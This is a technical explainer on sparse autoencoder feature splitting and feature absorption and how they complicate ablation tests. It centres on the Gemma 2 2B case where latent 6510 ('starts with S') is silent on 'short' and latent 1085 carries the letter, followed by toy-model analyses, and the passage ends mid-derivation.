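# Feature absorption and feature splitting in ablation tests of sparse autoencoder latents

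## What a latent, its label and an ablation are

Feature splitting and feature absorption are two ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can spread one concept over several of its units. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, hoping to break those states into parts that a person can understand. Both phenomena complicate ablation tests, in which a researcher switches off a unit and measures how the model's output changes. For example, the model may still name a word's first letter correctly after a researcher switches off a unit that fires on words beginning with S and seems to represent that property. In one well-documented case, the unit does not fire on the word "short", and a different unit represents its first letter.

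A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. A single entry of this vector rarely corresponds to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then has a direction in the space of activations instead of an entry of its own, and the directions overlap a little. If only a few features are present on any one token, a method that looks for sparse combinations of directions may find them.

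### The autoencoder

Let a be the activation vector of one token at one layer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the SAE as two steps:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step is the encoder. It produces the vector f, which has many more entries than a, and each entry is the activation of one latent. To compute it, the encoder multiplies a by that latent's row of the matrix W_enc, adds a bias and applies the function σ, which turns negative results into zero. (Some SAEs use a variant, JumpReLU, that also zeroes any result below a threshold learned for each latent.) The second step, the decoder, builds an approximation â of the original vector. Each latent has one column of W_dec, its decoder direction d_i, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the activations:

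â = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing it with newer ones, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which pushes most latents to zero on each token, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Other designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents instead. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

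Neither term refers to concepts or requires a latent's encoder row to agree with its decoder column. When a latent fires is therefore a separate question from what it writes, and absorption depends on a mismatch between the two.

The reconstruction also leaves something out. The SAE error term is the missing part, ε = a − â, and with it the decomposition becomes exact:

a = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i + ε

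In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found that the reconstruction error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations.

### Latent, feature and label

A latent is a unit of the SAE. A feature is a concept that the language model itself represents, and a latent may or may not match one. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, but Chanin and colleagues separate the terms because they study cases where the two differ. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) explain the distinction by comparing latents with neurons. A neuron is part of the model, whereas a latent is a learned approximation fitted to the model afterwards.

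A label is a short description of a latent, such as "starts with S", written by a person or a language model after looking at text on which the latent fires. The SAEBench suite automates this, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure. For each latent, the software collects 21-token windows of text: 12 windows around the latent's strongest activations, 7 drawn with probability proportional to activation, and 10 at random. A language model reads 10 of the strongest windows and 5 of the weighted ones and writes a description. A language model acting as judge then receives the four remaining activating windows shuffled among the ten random ones, and uses the description to guess which of them make the latent fire. The share of correct guesses is the latent's interpretability score.

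Other pipelines sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 texts for each latent, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that weak firings count as much as strong ones. Because the latent fired on all of these texts, they can show that whatever fires the latent fits the label, but not that everything fitting the label fires the latent. The scoring step does little to fix this. Text that fits the label but doesn't fire the latent appears there only if one of the ten random windows happens to contain it, and each such case lowers the latent's score by at most one fourteenth.

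Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct cases on which it fires. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Suppose a text contains 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 70 tokens, 68 of which start with S. Its precision is 97%, its recall 68% and its F1 0.80. Someone who inspects only its firings will see almost nothing but tokens that start with S and will label it "starts with S", without seeing the 32 it missed.

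Tian and colleagues measured something close to recall. They gave a language model 15 activating texts for a latent, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. They took 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened examples. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among the 1,347, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts did not seem to be at fault. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating texts. The 6% share is small, but the filter probably favours simple latents, and the test covers only text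 that closely resembles the examples, while a label usually covers a wider range.

A convincing label is also weak evidence that the latent matches a feature. In a 2021 experiment recounted by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that scored highest along various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences.

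### Probes

Measuring a latent's recall requires a list of correct answers that does not depend on the latent. For first letters, the list comes from the spelling. Researchers then compare the latent with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on activation vectors with known answers. The probe learns a weight vector w and a bias, and classifies an activation vector a as positive when w · a plus the bias is above zero. The vector w also serves as a reference direction for the concept. Its cosine similarity with a latent's encoder row or decoder direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) indicates how closely the latent is related to the concept, and researchers often use it to pick out the main latent for that concept. A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, so probes do not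 replace ablations.

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only k latents. The researcher chooses the k latents that together classify best, then trains an ordinary probe on them. To choose the latents, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on all latents with a penalty on its weights and keep the k latents with the largest weights, while Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average activation on positive and negative examples. With k = 1, the method finds the best single latent. Raising k shows whether one latent or several represent the concept. Chanin and colleagues count a concept as split if adding a second latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

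### Zero-ablation

Zero-ablation sets a latent's activation to zero and lets the rest of the model run on what remains. It needs a metric m, a number that rises with the behaviour under study. For subject-verb agreement after the words "The teacher", m could be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record m.
2. At the chosen layer and token, encode a into f, decode it into â, and store the error ε = a − â.
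3. Set f_i to zero for the latent in question and leave every other latent as it was.
4. Decode the altered f, add ε back, and put the result where a was.
5. Run the remaining layers and record m again.

Step 4 yields a − f_i d_i, the original vector minus the latent's contribution. Without the stored error, the model would run on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the measurement would mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that with the stored error, the model with the SAE inserted gives the same outputs as the original model until somebody changes a latent. But adding the error back also means that any part of the concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place through every ablation.

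Suppose an SAE without biases reconstructs the activation vector a = (2.1, 1.0) from two active latents, one with direction (1, 0) and activation 2, the other with direction (0, 1) and activation 0.9. The reconstruction is (2, 0.9) and the error is (0.1, 0.1). Ablating the first latent while keeping the error gives (0, 0.9) + (0.1, 0.1) = (0.1, 1.0). Ablating a third latent whose activation on this token is 0 would leave a unchanged, even if that latent's direction were also (1, 0).

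For any model and any metric, ablating a latent with f_i = 0 changes nothing, because f_i d_i = 0. This zero effect doesn't show whether the model uses the concept on that token.

The ablation effect is the metric after the ablation minus the metric before it:

effect = m(with f_i = 0) − m(original)

Below, a negative effect means that the behaviour weakened. If m falls from 8 to 2, the effect is −6. Marks and colleagues define effects this way. Chanin and colleagues describe the same convention in their main text, but the algorithm in their appendix subtracts in the opposite order, which gives a positive number for the same fall.

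Running these steps for thousands of active latents takes a separate partial run of the model for each one, so researchers often estimate the effect from the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, 0 − f_i, and takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all latents together. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers. There they used integrated gradients, which needs more computation because it sums gradients at ten points between the original value and the new one. As with actual ablation, an inactive latent scores zero because its activation doesn't change.

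### Joint ablation

Joint ablation zeroes a chosen set S of latents in the same run:

a′ = a − Σ_{i∈S} f_i d_i

Papers that use h for the activation vector and z for the latents write the ablation as h′ = h − Σ_{i∈S} z_i d_i. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) computes the subtraction directly, while *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encodes, zeroes the latents in S, decodes and adds the reconstruction error back, which gives the same vector. Papers differ in where they apply the ablation. The second paper ablates only at the last position of the prompt, whereas *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image encoder, subtracts the latent's contribution from every token.

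Removing many latents at once may harm a model whatever they represent, so a joint ablation needs a control, usually a random set of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses control latents that also resemble the chosen ones in how often and how strongly they fire. This is a stricter comparison, because a random latent is inactive on most tokens and ablating it there does nothing.

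Ablating latents together need not have the same effect as the sum of ablating each alone. The subtractions add up at the layer where they happen, but the later layers are not linear. If either of two latents is enough for the model to produce the answer, ablating each alone may do almost nothing, while ablating both removes the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues chose zero-ablation for two of their tests for a related reason. Steering, which pushes a latent to some other value, can change a model's behaviour through a few important latents even when many others carry the same concept, whereas zeroing removes the concept entirely only if the researcher has found all of them.

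### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the replacement of one general latent in a small SAE by several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In an invented example, a small SAE has a latent that fires on the name of any musical instrument. A larger SAE trained on the same activations instead has separate latents for string, wind and percussion instruments, which together fire on every instrument. A researcher who ablates the strings latent will find that the model still treats "flute" as an instrument, as the label "string instruments" would lead them to expect. To remove the general concept, the researcher would need to ablate all three latents.

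Feature absorption needs a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only where the parent does. Every piano is an instrument, so "piano" is a child of "instrument". Imagine a second SAE that keeps its general instrument latent, labelled "musical instruments". This latent fires on "violin", "flute" and "drum", but it does not fire on "piano". A separate latent labelled "piano" fires there, and its decoder direction contains the piano direction plus a portion of the instrument direction. This piano latent is the absorbing latent. The reconstruction is as good as before, and using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Ablating the general latent on "piano" has exactly zero effect because it is inactive there, while ablating the piano latent removes both "piano" and "instrument".

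Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a harmful kind of splitting. For ablation tests, the labels make ordinary splitting easier to notice, because each label is visibly narrower than the concept. After absorption, the general latent keeps its general label, and neither that label nor the label "piano" shows the exception. A k-sparse probe for "instrument" would also give different results in the two cases. In the split SAE, adding a second and a third latent would each raise F1 a good deal, whereas in the SAE with absorption, adding the piano latent would recover only one word and hardly change F1.

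Absorption can also be partial. The general latent then still fires on "piano", but weakly, and the piano latent supplies the rest of the instrument direction. Ablating the general latent removes only its small contribution, so the researcher measures a much smaller effect than they would expect based on the label.

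## The "starts with S" latent and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a case in Gemma 2 2B that closely resembles the piano example. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. Its input is the residual stream, the activation vector that each layer reads and adds to, after the fourth of the model's 26 layers (layer 3, counting from 0). It has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59. A program can find a token's first letter from its spelling, but the model receives each token whole and must have learned the first letter during training.

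### The prompt and the metric

The prompt gives the model a few solved examples and leaves the last one open. A prompt about "short" in this format could be:

```
lamp has the first letter: L
river has the first letter: R
short has the first letter:
```

The model should continue with S. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B named the first letter with high accuracy for tokens of every length, but it spelled out whole tokens less accurately as they got longer.

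The researchers edit the activation at the token for "short", including its leading space, and not at the colon where the model gives its answer. The change then has to pass through 22 more layers, and attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, have to carry its effects to the end of the prompt. On a sample prompt, Chanin and colleagues found that this transfer happens near layer 18, well after the edit at layer 3. Ablating a latent at the word after the transfer has little effect, whatever the latent represents, because the information about the letter has already been copied to the end of the prompt.

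The metric uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. With y as the correct letter and g[l] as the logit of the capital letter l at the end of the prompt, the metric is

m = g[y] − (1/25) Σ_{l ≠ y} g[l]

The metric m is the logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the 25 wrong ones. An ablation that shifts all 26 logits equally leaves m unchanged. If m falls by 6, the ratio of S's probability to the geometric mean of the other letters' probabilities shrinks by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

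Because m subtracts the mean logit of the wrong letters, it changes little when only one of them gains. Suppose S has a logit of 20 and every other letter has 10, so that m is 10. If an ablation raised H to 20 and changed nothing else, the model would give S and H equal probability, yet m would only fall to 9.6. Chanin and colleagues discuss an alternative that subtracts the highest wrong logit instead of the mean, and in this example it would fall from 10 to 0. The problem matters less for large effects, because a single wrong letter would have to gain 150 points to lower m by 6. A fall of that size means that S has lost ground to the other letters in general. The fall doesn't show which letter the model would now name, and for "short" the paper reports only the change in m.

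### Latents 6510 and 1085

To find the main latent for S, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the word's position. They used tokens made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and held out 20% for testing. They then picked the SAE latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe, which was the latent at index 6510.

Latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier of tokens that start with S. It therefore fires on at least 68% of the S tokens in the test, the recall it would have if every firing were correct, so "starts with S" is a reasonable name for it. But it doesn't fire on some S tokens, including "short", that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell.

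The researchers based the name "starts with S" on their probe. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for SAE latents, a small language model labeled 6510 "references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context". The same dashboard lists the ten tokens whose logits the latent's decoder direction raises most, and all ten start with S (such as "SPS", "SRA" and "Snyder"). Someone searching the site's labels for a first-letter latent would miss 6510, but someone who looked at the promoted tokens would probably guess its role. Neither would find any hint about "short" in the label, the token list or the roughly 81,000 firings in the dashboard's sample (1.711% of the tokens in 36,864 text passages of 128 tokens each).

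Latent 1085 fires on forms of the word "short", including "SHORT". Chanin and colleagues call such a latent token-aligned, since it follows one token and its variants. In their sample prompt, which contains several words starting with S, latent 6510 fires on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead.

### The ablation on "short"

The researchers zero one latent at the token, measure m again, and restore the latent before moving on to the next. Only latents active on "short" can have any effect, and with an L0 of 59 that probably leaves a few dozen candidates out of 16,384. Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while the effects of all the other latents were well below 0.5. Latent 6510 had no effect because it was inactive.

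The size of the effect is surprising at first, because the decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe. This is more than chance would give, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. But it is only about a fifth of the cosine similarity for latent 6510, which must therefore be about 0.6.

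The activation makes up the difference. What a latent adds along the probe direction is its activation times the cosine, provided that decoder directions have length 1. Latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 does. The paper words this comparison as if both latents fired on "short", but 6510 is silent there, so the figure only makes sense against 6510's activation on other S words. Taking that usual activation as the unit:

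| | Cosine with the S probe | Activation | Amount written along the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6510 on a typical S word | about 0.6 | 1 | about 0.6 |
| 6510 on "short" | about 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1085 on "short" | 0.12 | about 5 | about 0.6 |

The later layers thus receive about as much of the S direction on "short" as on other words, but a different latent supplies it. The exception for "short" is in how the SAE divides the activation among its latents, not in the language model.

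This also explains why a search by cosine alone would miss latent 1085. In a plot of every latent's cosine with the S probe, latent 6510 stands out clearly, while 1085, at 0.12, does not. Chanin and colleagues report that most of the absorbing latents they detected had cosines between about 0.05 and 0.15.

### The projection control

Ablating latent 1085 could lower m even if the latent contains no information about the letter S itself. The latent represents the word "short", so without it the model may be unable to identify which word the prompt is asking about, and therefore unable to name its first letter.

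The objection is serious because latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe. Only about 1.4% (0.12²) of its squared length lies along the probe, so almost all of what the ablation removes is something other than the letter direction.

Chanin and colleagues answered with a second ablation. Let p be the probe direction scaled to length 1, d the decoder direction of 1085 and f its activation on "short". The decoder direction splits into a part along the probe and a part perpendicular to it:

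d = (d · p) p + d⊥

Ordinary zero-ablation turns the activation vector a into a − f d. The control projects the probe direction out of d and ablates what is left, which gives a − f d⊥. This removes everything that latent 1085 writes about "short" except the S component. If losing the word's identity caused the fall in m, the control should lower m by almost as much as ordinary ablation does.

Latent 1085 no longer appeared in the plot of ablation effects, and Chanin and colleagues concluded that its component along the probe was responsible for the model's behaviour.

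The calculation above assumes that the S component stays in the activation during the control, but the paper describes the projection in one sentence and gives no formula. If the researchers recompute the SAE error term after altering the latent, the S component moves into the error term and stays in the activation, as it should. If the unablated run already lacked the S component, the model would have lost information about the first letter before the comparison began, and a small further effect would show very little.

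Even on the favourable reading, the control answers the objection but doesn't quite prove the stronger conclusion. Removing only the word's identity does almost no damage, while removing the identity and the S component together does a lot. Neither ablation removes only the S component, f (d · p) p, and keeps the identity. If the model could work out the letter either from an S direction or from knowing that the word is "short", removing only the S component would also do little, just as ablating one of two latents does little when either is enough for the answer.

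*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports all three kinds of ablation for a different direction, the first principal component of the activations, along which they vary most. The study took the 50 latents with the largest effects in each of nine models and added up the increases in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the parts along the direction raised the loss by 0.69, and removing the perpendicular parts raised it by 1.55. These sum to 2.23, but removing the whole contributions raised the loss by only 1.99. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the perpendicular parts alone raised the loss slightly more than removing the whole contributions (0.84 against 0.79), and removing the parallel parts lowered it a little. These discrepancies are modest, but for "short" the gap between more than 6 and nearly nothing is large enough that the S component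 must matter in some way. The missing ablation would show whether it matters on its own.

### Ablating 6510 on "short" and on other words

A researcher who started from the label "starts with S" would ablate latent 6510 and find no effect on "short", because the latent is inactive on that token. The result therefore doesn't show that 6510 merely correlates with S words and plays no part in how the model spells them. It could also mislead the researcher into concluding that the model doesn't use an S direction to name the first letter of "short", which the effect of latent 1085 contradicts.

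When latent 6510 does fire on an S word, ablating it removes the S component that it writes, so m should fall unless other latents supply enough of the same direction. Chanin and colleagues don't give the size of this effect for each word. In a test that is part of their results for all 26 letters, they replaced one letter with another by editing the main latents of both, and some words changed completely while others didn't change at all.

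An average over many words can hide this pattern. Suppose a researcher ablates 6510 on 100 words that start with S, and m falls by 6 on 70 of them and does not change on the other 30. A reader who sees only the average effect, −4.2, could conclude that the latent carries most of the S information on every word, when it carries all of it on some words and none on others. The test can also miss the problem completely if the researcher takes the words from the latent's strongest activations, as one does when checking a label, because 6510 fires on all of those words and "short" is not among them.

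Ablating 6510 and 1085 together would have the same effect on "short" as ablating 1085 alone, and the same effect on "sharp" as ablating 6510 alone, assuming that 1085 is inactive on "sharp". To remove "starts with S" from the whole vocabulary, a researcher would have to find the absorbing latents for all the S words that 6510 misses and ablate them together with 6510.

Chanin and colleagues' algorithm resets each latent before it ablates the next, and they report no joint ablation of the whole S group. The case therefore shows that one unexpected latent carries the letter on "short", but not how many latents carry S across the vocabulary, or whether the model could still spell S words with all of them ablated, for instance by using a part of the S direction left in the SAE error term.

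### Later tests on other models and words

Shi and colleagues, reviewing the experiment in 2026, judge that it supports absorption "for one latent in one dictionary" (a dictionary is another name for an SAE). But Chanin and colleagues went further in the original paper, using a version of the ablation test to count cases across letters and layers. They also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too. Absorption is therefore not peculiar to Gemma Scope, although all of these tests use first letters.

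Most later work on first letters has dropped the ablation. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the change that Karvonen and colleagues made for SAEBench: they measure directly how much each latent contributes along the probe direction, which also works in layers where ablating the word has no effect. For a latent i the quantity is its share of the total,

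(f_i d_i · p) / (a · p)

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this kind of score on first letters and on families of related concepts. It counts a token as fully absorbed if the main latents are all inactive, and the latent with the largest contribution supplies at least 40% of the total and has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. Latent 1085 easily meets the cosine threshold, and it would meet the 40% threshold if the total S component on "short" is at most 1.5 in the units of the table above. Such a score takes less compute than an ablation, but it measures only what a latent writes. The ablation and its control on "short" tested whether later layers use what the latent writes.

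Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran the closest thing to a large-scale version of the 1085 ablation. They zero-ablated latents that follow a single token, across six language models, and measured the model's logit for that token. The logit fell by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. These latents therefore help the model keep track of which word it is dealing with, as assumed in the objection to the "short" ablation, but the average effect was small. For latents on ordinary nouns, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of these latents changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.52. These figures are not comparable with the fall of 6 for "short", because the study did not measure first letters.

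The results also depended on how the SAEs were trained. With SAEs from LlamaScope, a collection for Llama models, the token's rank among the model's predictions recovered to within a factor of two of its original value 96 to 98% of the time. Ablations did more lasting damage in Gemma Scope SAEs. Repeating the "short" experiment with another family of SAEs could therefore give a quite different number even if absorption were just as common.

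*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts other than spelling, using families of nouns such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear" in the small model Pythia-160m. The experiments added directions to the residual stream at layer 6 instead of removing latents. Adding the general concept's direction raised the model's score for the correct category, subtracting it lowered the score, and random directions had less effect. Adding a specific noun's direction raised the score by the same median amount. This is consistent with the idea that directions for specific words also carry the general concept, as latent 1085 carries S. It is weaker evidence than an ablation, because a direction that can push the model towards a category may not be the one the model normally uses. *HiPACE* also uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that one shared direction for the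 family replaces separate directions for its members.

None of these studies repeats the ablation of 1085. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives the clearest hint about when to expect a case like it. The paper recommends testing a general label on each of the narrower concepts it covers, which for "starts with S" means testing each S word. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160 or more, it found that the general latent fires together with the specific one in most cases. The SAE in which 6510 misses "short" has a lower L0, 59.

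## A small model that shows why the general latent learns exceptions

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a gap like the one at "short" could come from the model, the SAE or the probe. Chanin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training an SAE on activation vectors they had built from features they chose.

### The toy experiment

The small model has four features, represented by orthogonal directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, which are chosen at random. One feature is present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. The SAE has four latents, one for each feature, and was trained on 100 million of these vectors with the usual L1 penalty on activation.

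When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent fired on only one feature and wrote that feature's direction.

The researchers then made one of the 5% features a child of the 25% feature. The child still occurred on 5% of inputs, but only when the parent was present, so it accompanied a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The SAE recovered the two remaining features as before, but it represented the parent and the child differently:

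| Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | the parent is present and the child is absent | the parent direction |
| Child latent | the child is present | the parent direction plus the child direction |

The small model reproduces the arrangement of latents 6510 and 1085 without a language model or a spelling task. Only the co-occurrence changed between the two runs, so it must have caused the exception. The parent latent's decoder direction matches the parent feature perfectly, so inspecting decoder directions alone would not reveal the exception.

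### Why the exception lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also give a proof. Let f1 and f2 be the directions of the parent and the child (f stood for latent activations earlier), and let z1 and z2 be the activations of their latents. The proof considers a family of SAEs with a dial δ that runs from 0, no absorption, to 1, full absorption:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | f1 − δf2 | f1 |
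| Child latent | f2 | f2 + δf1 |

If only the parent is present, the input is f1. Then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, and the SAE outputs f1. If both are present, the input is h = f1 + f2, and because the two directions are orthogonal and have length 1,

z1 = (f1 − δf2) · (f1 + f2) = 1 − δ

z2 = f2 · (f1 + f2) = 1

The output is (1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2. As δ grows, the parent latent contributes less of f1 and the child latent makes up exactly the difference. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so the reconstruction loss has no influence on δ.

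The sparsity term does. The activations add up to 2 − δ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone. If p11 is the share of inputs with both and p10 the share with only the parent, the average cost is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

This value falls steadily as δ rises, provided the child ever occurs. In the toy experiment, p11 is 0.05 and p10 is 0.20, so the value falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

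The proof assumes orthogonal features, an SAE without biases, and weights from this family. It shows that more absorption always gives a lower loss within the family, but not whether another arrangement would have an even lower loss or whether training would lead to absorption. The toy experiment partly fills this gap, since training arrived at the pattern for δ = 1.

The calculation also lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, to √(1 + δ²). SAE training commonly fixes every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise a latent could shrink its penalty by firing weakly and writing a long vector. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, redo the comparison with directions of length 1. When both features have magnitude 1, the activations on h then add up to

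(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This also keeps falling from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but it ends at √2, about 1.41, instead of 1. With the toy experiment's rates, the penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. This reduction is a little more than half of what the original proof gives.

The saving gets closer to the original figure when the child's own content is large compared with the parent's. If the parent has magnitude a and the child b, full absorption saves a + b − √(a² + b²) each time the two occur together, which is 59% of a when the magnitudes are equal. Latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, so the rest of what it writes is about eight times as large as its S component, and the formula gives a saving of about 94% of a. The pressure towards absorption may therefore be stronger for a word like "short" than in the toy experiment.

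### Ablating the toy latents

Chanin and colleagues did not ablate latents in the toy model, but the weights determine what would happen. The following results are arithmetic from the formulas above, for the input h = f1 + f2:

| Ablated | What remains of h | At δ = 0 | At δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | δf1 + f2 | f2 | f1 + f2 |
| Child latent | (1 − δ)f1 | f1 | nothing |
| Both | nothing | nothing | nothing |

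Without absorption, ablating each latent removes what its label suggests, while full absorption gives the same results as the "piano" example.

Ablating both latents removes the parent at every δ, but it also removes the child's meaning. To remove "starts with S" (f1) and keep "short" (f2), a researcher would have to subtract only the part of each latent's contribution that lies along f1. That is easy in a toy model, where f1 is known. In a language model, the direction would have to come from a probe, and a researcher who trusts the probe that much could subtract its direction from the activation vector without using the SAE.

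The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. At δ = 1, ablating the parent latent removes the parent completely on 80% of its occurrences and does nothing on the other 20%. If there were four children, each with its own absorbing latent and each accompanying a different 20% of the parent's occurrences, the ablation would remove the parent on only the remaining 20%. With a fifth such child, the parent latent would never fire, and the result would be ordinary feature splitting.

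These figures measure how much of a direction an ablation removes. The toy model has no later layers, so it can't show how much the ablation would change behaviour.

### Partial absorption

In the experiment so far every feature had the same magnitude each time it occurred, which is unlikely in a language model. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's magnitude vary, with a variance of 0.1, and trained the SAE again. They list these sample inputs and activations:

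| Parent magnitude | Child magnitude | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent fires at almost the same strength whatever the parent's magnitude is, so it writes about the same amount of the parent direction each time. The table implies that this amount is 0.78, because the parent latent supplies the remaining 0.22 when the parent's magnitude is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. The activation of 1.27 is consistent with this, since a vector with 0.78 of the parent and 1 of the child has length √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. When the parent's magnitude is below 0.78, the child latent writes too much of the parent direction, and the parent latent switches off because it cannot fire negatively to correct the excess.

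This is partial absorption. A single latent that writes both features cannot change their magnitudes relative to each other, so the parent latent adds a weak correction. When both features have magnitude 1, the activations still add up to only 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents.

Ablating the parent latent would remove all of the parent direction in the top row, 22% in the second, 13% in the third, and none in the last, although the parent is present in all four. A test that counts absorption only where the parent latent is completely inactive would find it in the last row but miss it in the two rows above.

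### When the child sometimes occurs alone

"Short" always starts with S, but many relations between concepts hold only most of the time. Chanin and colleagues tested a child feature that occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, again with all magnitudes fixed at 1. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 and the child latent at 1.05. This corresponds to a δ of about 0.33, so absorption was weaker but still present.

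When the child feature appears without the parent, its latent still writes some of the parent direction, which adds reconstruction error and so limits absorption. In these cases the latent fired at 0.95, which by the same arithmetic writes about 0.30 of the absent parent. Ablating the latent, with the SAE error term added back, would subtract that amount from an activation that contained none of the parent direction, leaving about -0.30 along it. The later layers of a real model might react to that negative value.

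### Absorption without a penalty on activation

BatchTopK SAEs have no penalty on activation strength. They keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so that k latents per input are active on average. Chanin and colleagues tested one on a larger toy model with 12 orthogonal features and found the absorption pattern again. The parent occurred with probability 0.4, the child accompanied it with probability 0.6, and the other ten features occurred independently with probability 0.15 each.

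The paper's text gives k as 2, but a figure caption gives 12. The value 2 makes more sense and also explains the result. The input contains 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 features on average, so an SAE with one latent per feature would exceed its budget of 2 and have to drop some features. Full absorption uses one latent wherever the parent occurs, with or without the child. This lowers the average to 1.90, which is within the budget. With a budget of 3, the SAE would gain nothing by absorbing the parent, so this experiment does not show that every BatchTopK SAE will absorb.

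Jin and colleagues make the general argument for TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents on each input. Absorption reduces the latents needed for h from two to one, so the SAE can use the free one for something else. They state in a lemma that the constraint favours moving δ towards 1, but their proof compares only δ = 0 and δ = 1. Both latents are active for any δ between 0 and 1, so partly absorbing the parent doesn't reduce the number of active latents, whereas an L1 penalty falls steadily as δ increases.

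### Theories that do not assume these weights

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops the assumption that the weights belong to one family. Dorrell analyses an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, in which the activations can take any non-negative values, even values that a simple encoder could not compute, and derives a condition that every local minimum of the loss must satisfy.

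For a pair of latents A and B, the condition is that minus the cosine similarity of their decoder directions must lie within the range of (b − m)/m over all inputs where A is silent. Here b is B's activation on an input and m is B's average activation over all inputs. This form assumes that B's lowest activation is zero.

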